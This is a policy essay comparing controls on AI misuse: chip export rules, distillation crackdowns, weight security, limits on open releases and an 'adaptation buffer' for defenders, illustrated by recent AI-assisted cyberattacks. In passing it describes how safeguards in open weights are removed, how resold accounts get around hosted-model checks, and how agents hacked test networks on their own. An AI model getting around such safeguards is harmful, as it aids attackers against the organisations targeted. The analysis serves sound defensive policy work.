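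Of the three rules, only the one on approved copies would directly limit who runs a model. It can't work for weights that anyone can already download, because those weights also run on older chips. A developer would have to encrypt future models so that only approved chips could unlock them. Users could still run such a model on their own premises, but they couldn't freely copy it, and it would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.

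The paper also suggests limiting the computing power available to unapproved work, partly to stop people from removing safeguards. But it acknowledges elsewhere that removing them takes very little computation. A limit low enough to prevent their removal would make the chips useless for most ordinary work.

Old chips are a deeper problem because a group needs only eight of them to run one model. If uncontrolled chips fell from 100% of the world's supply to 5%, the group could probably still find eight. The paper compares the transition to controlled chips with the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-damaging chemicals while existing equipment stayed in use. The comparison is imperfect because damage to the ozone layer depended on the total amount released, so every replaced refrigerator helped.

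### Chips that are already out of reach

American rules let most installed chips keep running. Holland & Knight (2026) quote BIS guidance from May that lets "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using and servicing their chips until further notice, but the guidance does not define "bona fide". The November rule is stricter for data centres that serve large Chinese customers, but it gives operators little reason to report small Chinese customers.

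Some Chinese companies may have bought chips through subsidiaries abroad. Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips this way. After the administration stopped enforcing Biden's worldwide chip rule in May 2025, some sellers were unsure whether the older licence requirement still applied. BIS says it never lapsed.

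Estimates of chip smuggling are large and uncertain. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If each chip uses about two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly 750,000 chips, enough for more than 90,000 eight-chip servers.

The public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Much of that gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. The figures also include ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. Price is a better clue, because servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, which is typical of AI servers. The article doesn't show publicly how the firm derived the 1.5-gigawatt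 figure from these statistics.

China also makes its own accelerators. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes a second, close to the H100's. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C alone in 2026. Sixteen 910Cs can hold one copy of Kimi K3, so 600,000 would be enough for 37,500 copies if Huawei met its target and nobody used the chips for anything else.

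Huawei's systems already support Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the share of China's inference that runs on Chinese chips is harder to establish. High-bandwidth memory may limit those chips' output more than arithmetic speed does, and the United States has separately restricted exports of that memory to China since December 2024.

Consumer hardware is a smaller source of computing power, but it is the hardest to control. The eight desktop machines that ran GLM 5.3 have a combined TPP of about 16,000, roughly 1/750 of the November threshold. Governments could require shops to record who buys such machines, but they would be tracking engineers, students and film studios to find a few criminals, who could avoid this by buying second-hand.

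### What this means for each kind of actor

Limits on chips matter most to a state or company that wants to use AI on a large scale. By the earlier estimate, a million agents running K3.1 Pro would need at least 10,500 B200s, more than 30 times the November threshold. A government can often detect and delay purchases of that size. If a developer is already short of chips, each one it can't get further limits what it can do.

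For China, however, this limits growth in use without preventing it. If SemiAnalysis's estimate is right, the smuggled chips could in theory run tens of millions of agents, not counting those run on Chinese-made chips. A poorer state with no chip industry would find large-scale use much harder. Yet neither country would need many chips for espionage. A campaign against thirty organisations might use a few dozen agents, which a handful of servers could run.

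Limits designed for data centres barely affect a criminal group. If it rents cloud servers, identity checks may force it to pay a front company or a dishonest reseller, and the cloud company can shut down its server after learning of an attack. The group can avoid both risks by buying the $32,000 desktop cluster. Chip rules would affect it only if it needed far more hardware to attack thousands of targets at once.

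Someone working alone may not be able to afford the hardware to run a large model. But an ordinary gaming card can run a smaller one, and several hosts sell cheap access to the larger ones. A host can ban that person's account, but controls on the sale of advanced chips have no practical effect on a gaming card the person already owns.

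## Can these controls replace control over the supply of chips?

Controls applied after training can't replace chip controls, because they can't slow the training of a rival's next model as a shortage of chips does. Security, filters and account bans limit who can use a model that already exists, and they lose much of their value once a comparable open-weight model comes out. Both approaches can delay criminals' access to a dangerous ability by months, but neither can prevent it permanently. The delay helps only if somebody uses it to protect the likely targets.

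### What a shortage of chips does

A developer that loses half its chips can take twice as long over the same training run or settle for a smaller model. It can also wait until better methods make the run affordable, which gives a rough way to estimate the delay. If a developer has 1/k of the computing power that an ability requires, and better methods reduce the requirement by a factor of r each year, then

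delay in years = log k ÷ log r

The estimates Barnett cites put r between 3 and 60, so losing half the chips (k = 2) delays a developer by two to eight months. This range is probably too low, because it assumes that the developer can use better methods as soon as they exist. Finding those methods takes experiments, which also need chips.

China's progress offers a check on the formula. If China has 5% of America's computing power, as DeepSeek's founder told investors, k is 20 and the formula gives a delay of between nine months and 2.7 years. Yet Chinese open-weight models have recently arrived three to seven months after comparable closed ones. The comparison is crude, partly because American companies use many of their chips to serve customers. But Chinese developers have also rented chips abroad, read published research and trained their models on the answers of American ones, which helped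 make up for the shortage. In the autumn of 2026, the US government restricted the rentals, and American companies made it harder to collect the answers.

### The reports of November 2026

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) provides the most specific evidence about the effects, though it relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies. It reports that Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

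Zhipu (Z.ai) had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One person attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. The model has roughly 3 trillion weights, four times as many as Zhipu's current one. Zhipu had hoped to finish and release it by the end of the year, but the same person thought the new chip rule could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also treats the chip rule and the American companies' measures as a joint threat to Chinese developers.

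This evidence is thin. A company running late has a reason to blame the US government, and Moonshot's figure is a forecast about a complete cut-off, which hasn't happened. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it can't have contributed much to the missed November date. The six-month baseline also depends on which releases count as major. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025 and K3 a year later, with smaller updates in between.

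If the forecast is right, though, open-weight models would fall much further behind closed ones. Suppose a developer's open model is three months behind the best closed model on the day it comes out. With six months between releases, the developer is six months behind on average and nine months behind just before its next release. With a year between releases, it is nine months behind on average and 15 at worst. Another open developer could fill the gap, but the strongest ones are Chinese and face the same rule. No control applied after training delays every later open model in this way.

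The rule may have unintentionally made it slightly cheaper for small users, including criminals, to run a single copy of a model. The Business Times also reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that the rental price of a B300 chip had fallen 7% since the end of October. Departing Chinese tenants may have caused some of that fall.

### Did scarcity make Chinese developers stronger?

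Critics of export controls argue that they lead Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently and give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. There is some evidence for both effects.

On 23 November, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. The chip rule had taken effect only four days earlier, so it can't have prompted the design, though years of chip scarcity may have. But developers with plenty of chips also want efficient models, because a model that needs less computing power leaves them more capacity to sell. Chinese developers also publish many of their methods, so American companies can use them on more hardware. Scarcity could therefore make Chinese models more efficient without bringing them closer to the leaders.

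The case is stronger for domestic chips. Huawei's planned output for 2026 is at least three times what an American official thought it could make the year before. A Chinese developer that can't buy from Nvidia has good reason to buy from Huawei and adapt its software to Huawei's systems. But China wanted its own chip industry anyway, and separate American controls on memory and chipmaking machines limit how fast that industry can grow. Even Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate*, an essay that criticizes American reliance on export controls, accepts that controls on chipmaking equipment still cause meaningful costs and delays.

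### Only the earliest route counts

A simple model shows how the controls interact. An attacker can use an ability from the earliest of four dates:

T = min(publication, theft, distillation, independent discovery)

Dates are counted in months from when the first developer reaches the ability. Publication includes anyone releasing a comparable open-weight model. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

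| Situation | Publication | Theft | Distillation | Independent discovery | Earliest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| Better security for the weights | 4 | 24 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| Later open release | 12 | 6 | 9 | 14 | 6 |
| Better security and later open release | 12 | 24 | 9 | 14 | 9 |
| The same, with slower distillation | 12 | 24 | 18 | 14 | 12 |

Delaying theft from month 6 to month 24 takes a lot of work but gains no time here, because the attacker can download a comparable model at month 4. Delaying the open release by eight months gains only two months, because the attacker can still steal the model at month 6. Doing both gains five months.

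A single control can delay the spread of an ability by many months when it blocks the only early route to it. Suppose a developer keeps a model entirely for its own research, so that nobody can distill it, and no comparable open model will appear for 16 months. If a thief could take the weights at month 3, security that delays the theft to month 24 gains 13 months, because the open model appears at month 16. Similarly, if a developer is about to publish the first open model with a dangerous new ability, and nobody could get that ability another way for eight months, keeping the weights private gains eight months.

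A single improvement looks even weaker when the date each route will open is uncertain. If each of the four routes has a 20% chance of opening within six months, independently of the others, the chance that at least one opens is 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%. Halving one route's chance lowers this overall chance only to 54%, while halving all four lowers it to 34%.

The routes aren't fully independent. A Chinese developer may distill an American model and publish the result, so measures against distillation can also delay publication. The dates also differ by actor. Publication helps everyone with suitable hardware, but a government that steals a model will probably not share it, so the theft doesn't help a criminal group.

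### Buying time and using it

Anthropic's position fits this model well. In its February report on distillation, the company argued that the practice strengthens the case for chip controls, because a developer needs chips both to train its own models and to distill on a large scale. It added that people had mistaken Chinese developers' rapid progress for proof that chip controls don't work, when part of that progress came from American models. Chips and a stronger model's answers can partly replace each other. A developer short of chips can save some reinforcement learning by starting from those answers, and a developer without them can spend more on its own training. Limiting both makes this substitution harder. Anthropic gains commercially from both policies, and the evidence on how much distillation contributes is mixed. GLM-5.5's delay is consistent with the argument, but it is only one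 case.

Even if Anthropic is right, the result is a bigger lead over Chinese developers, which may not keep others from reaching an ability that is dangerous at a fixed level. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, separates frontier targets, such as limiting who can train the most advanced models, from fixed-capability targets, such as stopping a novice from hacking a power grid. Chip controls can help with frontier targets, because the largest training clusters may contain hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop somebody from putting eight processors in a basement.

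Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could follow large shipments at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Enforcement would become more invasive and less effective each year. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that although enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, nuclear controls still took treaties, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

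Toner's alternative is to treat the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer". In the terms of the earliest-route model:

buffer = date the ability becomes widely available − date defenders can see it coming

Delaying open releases moves the first date later, and better tests and forecasts move the second one earlier. Both lengthen the buffer, but tests and forecasts do so without restricting anybody. Toner supports both. During the buffer, a government could train the operators of power and water systems, get new defensive tools into common software, and plan how to recover from a major attack. To prepare for biological threats, it could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and fund broad-spectrum vaccines.

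These measures take very different amounts of time. A company can install a software update in a day and a government can buy masks in months, but a new vaccine usually takes years. A six-month buffer therefore helps much more with the first two, and the case for delaying access is stronger where the defence is slow. Toner admits that the strategy could fail if several threats arrived at once, or if someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. Toner applies the argument only to people misusing AI, not to AI systems that escape human control.

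*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability that has spread to a given extent. It argues that limiting the spread becomes less feasible as more developers appear, and that doing so also blocks useful applications along with harmful ones.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further and want resilience to become central, calling it the most neglected part of the defences against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection that works even when an attacker has one. They also accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, which puts their view closer to Toner's. They announce STABL, a new research organisation that plans to propose ways of improving resilience, so the essay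 is more an agenda than evidence that resilience will be enough. In *You Can't Export Control the Future*, the International Center for Law & Economics expects AI security to end up looking like cybersecurity or fraud prevention. Banks, for example, accept that some criminals will obtain card numbers and concentrate on detecting and limiting losses.

Nvidia, Microsoft and the other signatories of the July letter on open weights argue that open competition serves security better than restriction, because wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The Just Security essay makes a separate argument about influence. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and most governments and start-ups will build on open models. If the United States restricted its own open models, the essay argues, it would probably not slow China and would send those users to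 Chinese developers. That may be true, but it concerns whose technology the world uses, and a hospital under attack is little better off if the attacker's model is American.

Hedlin argues that American open models could be safer. Under Hedlin's proposal, the US government would promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models met set standards for performance and safety, paid only on delivery. It would also favour secure open models in its own purchasing. Closed developers would sell open developers the right to distill the closed models. Hedlin thinks Washington and Beijing would find it easier to agree on safety rules if both had leading open models that the rules would cover.

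The plan depends on safeguards that users can't remove, and none yet exist for hacking. An attacker can also ignore the safer model and download a less restricted one. Paid distillation would probably make strong open models available sooner, which would shorten the buffer Toner wants to use. It might still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as giving customers independence from foreign suppliers.

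### What recent hacking shows

Cyberattacks are the best test of these positions, because attackers already use AI for them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The agency blamed attack software that people could combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API is the connection through which programs send requests to a hosted model.

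The software runs a model as an agent that searches for weaknesses, tries to exploit them and learns from its failures. Security teams originally built such tools to test their own defences. Attackers reportedly used Artex, the most prominent of these tools, in a breach of the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

Neither way of getting a model requires the attacker to train one, so the shortage of training chips didn't stop these attacks. Resold access can also get around identity checks on hosted models. The rise in attacks began within weeks of Zhipu publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, but this is weak evidence that the release caused it, because the NCSC named six pieces of attack software but no model.

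So far the evidence favours resilience. The NCSC said the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. An agent can now take minutes to find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that once went unnoticed for years. The attacks are also easy to detect because they are noisy, though future tools may be quieter.

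The signatories' claim that wide access favours defenders is weaker, at least for now. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because nobody can yet rely on automated defence. Defenders do benefit in one important way: companies now find and repair flaws quickly, according to the agency's head, Richard Horne, quoted in Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Large suppliers fix hundreds in a single update, and the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand in one month.

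In early November, officials said they had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in repairs. This probably doesn't contradict the agency's warning three weeks later, because the repairs concern newly discovered software flaws, while the attacks since September used familiar weaknesses in how organisations set up and maintain their systems.

Good basic security may not be enough for much longer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a test on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. Zero Energy has stronger security than the small, weakly defended simulation that Claude Mythos Preview beat in April, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the summer,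 never broke in.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. With only 12 attempts, the true success rate could be as low as about 78%, but even that would worry network operators. If an open model could do the same at a similar cost, a criminal group could try a thousand networks for $50,000.

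Several conditions made the test easier for the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers don't get the same help from them. A mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. No security team was watching the network, which matters because the NCSC thinks today's AI attacks are easy to notice. The result shows that stronger defences alone didn't keep these models out, but it gives little evidence about whether a security team would have caught them.

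The NCSC treated it as a significant step up in capability anyway. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC told organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install security updates within hours.

### How long do defenders have?

GPT-6 Astra was in use by September. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind at hacking, one of them will match it between January and April 2027. Much of that lag had passed before AISI published its result, which left defenders one to five months. Earlier access for testers or faster publication would give defenders more time without delaying any models.

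The previous jump suggests how a buffer might end. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's easier network attack. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published less than four months later, completed the same attack in only one of ten runs. Attackers may therefore get an unreliable version of a new ability within months, but wait longer for one that works most of the time. Even an unreliable model can be useful to an attacker with a thousand possible targets.

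Chip limits could lengthen this buffer. Moonshot's next major model will arrive in April 2027 if it follows K3.1 Pro after six months, or in October if that interval doubles. The delay at Moonshot could therefore give defenders at most six more months, and only if DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and others didn't publish an equally capable model first. The chip rule also won't have its full effect until the grace period for existing data centres ends in February.

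The buffer could just as easily be shorter. Someone might get past a hosted model's safeguards through a resold account, or write better attack software for an existing open model. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said in June that defenders should think in months rather than years.

In a few months, a large bank can close forgotten accounts, disconnect old servers and speed up its updates. A small water company with one technician and control equipment it can't switch off can do much less in that time. More than a thousand kernel repairs in a month is over 30 a day, and somebody has to test and install the relevant ones. Each published repair can also reveal to attackers where the flaw was, as the Firefox tests of GLM-5.3 showed. Faster repairs protect organisations that install them quickly but put the others at greater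 risk, so funding the slowest organisations might do more good than strengthening the best-defended ones further.

### Which controls work against whom

The ratings below are judgments about the situation in December 2026. "Strong" means the control stops most attempts by that kind of actor, "partial" means it causes a real delay or cost, and "weak" means the actor can usually get around it cheaply. For comparison, the first row rates control over the supply of chips for training.

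| Control point | State-backed laboratory | Criminal group | Person working alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips for training | **Partial.** Its next model comes later, but smuggled and domestic chips remain. | **Partial.** It trains nothing, but the open models it uses may come later. | **Partial.** Small models that learn from larger ones may also come later. |
| Accounts, filters and bans on hosted models | **Weak.** It can use front companies and has models of its own. | **Partial.** Bans raise its costs, but resellers offer replacement accounts. | **Strong**, until a comparable open model is available. |
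| Measures against distillation | **Partial.** It gets less training data and pays more for it. | **Weak.** It rarely trains models, and any delay to open ones is uncertain. | **Weak.** The same applies. |
| Security of closed weights | **Partial.** Good security slows it, but may not stop a top-priority operation. | **Strong** at developers that reach SL3. | **Strong.** Even basic measures stop most amateurs. |
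| Safeguards inside published weights | **Weak.** It can retrain the model. | **Weak.** It can download a version without refusals. | **Partial.** Missing specialist knowledge is hard to restore, but refusals are not a serious obstacle. |
| Law against publishing weights | **Weak.** It can train or steal a model and keep it private. | **Partial.** It works only if the US and China both restrict release. | **Partial.** The same applies, and older models stay available. |
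| Chips and cloud services for running models | **Partial.** It can run fewer agents, but enough for espionage. | **Weak.** One rented server or a desktop cluster is enough. | **Weak.** A gaming card or a cheap host is enough. |
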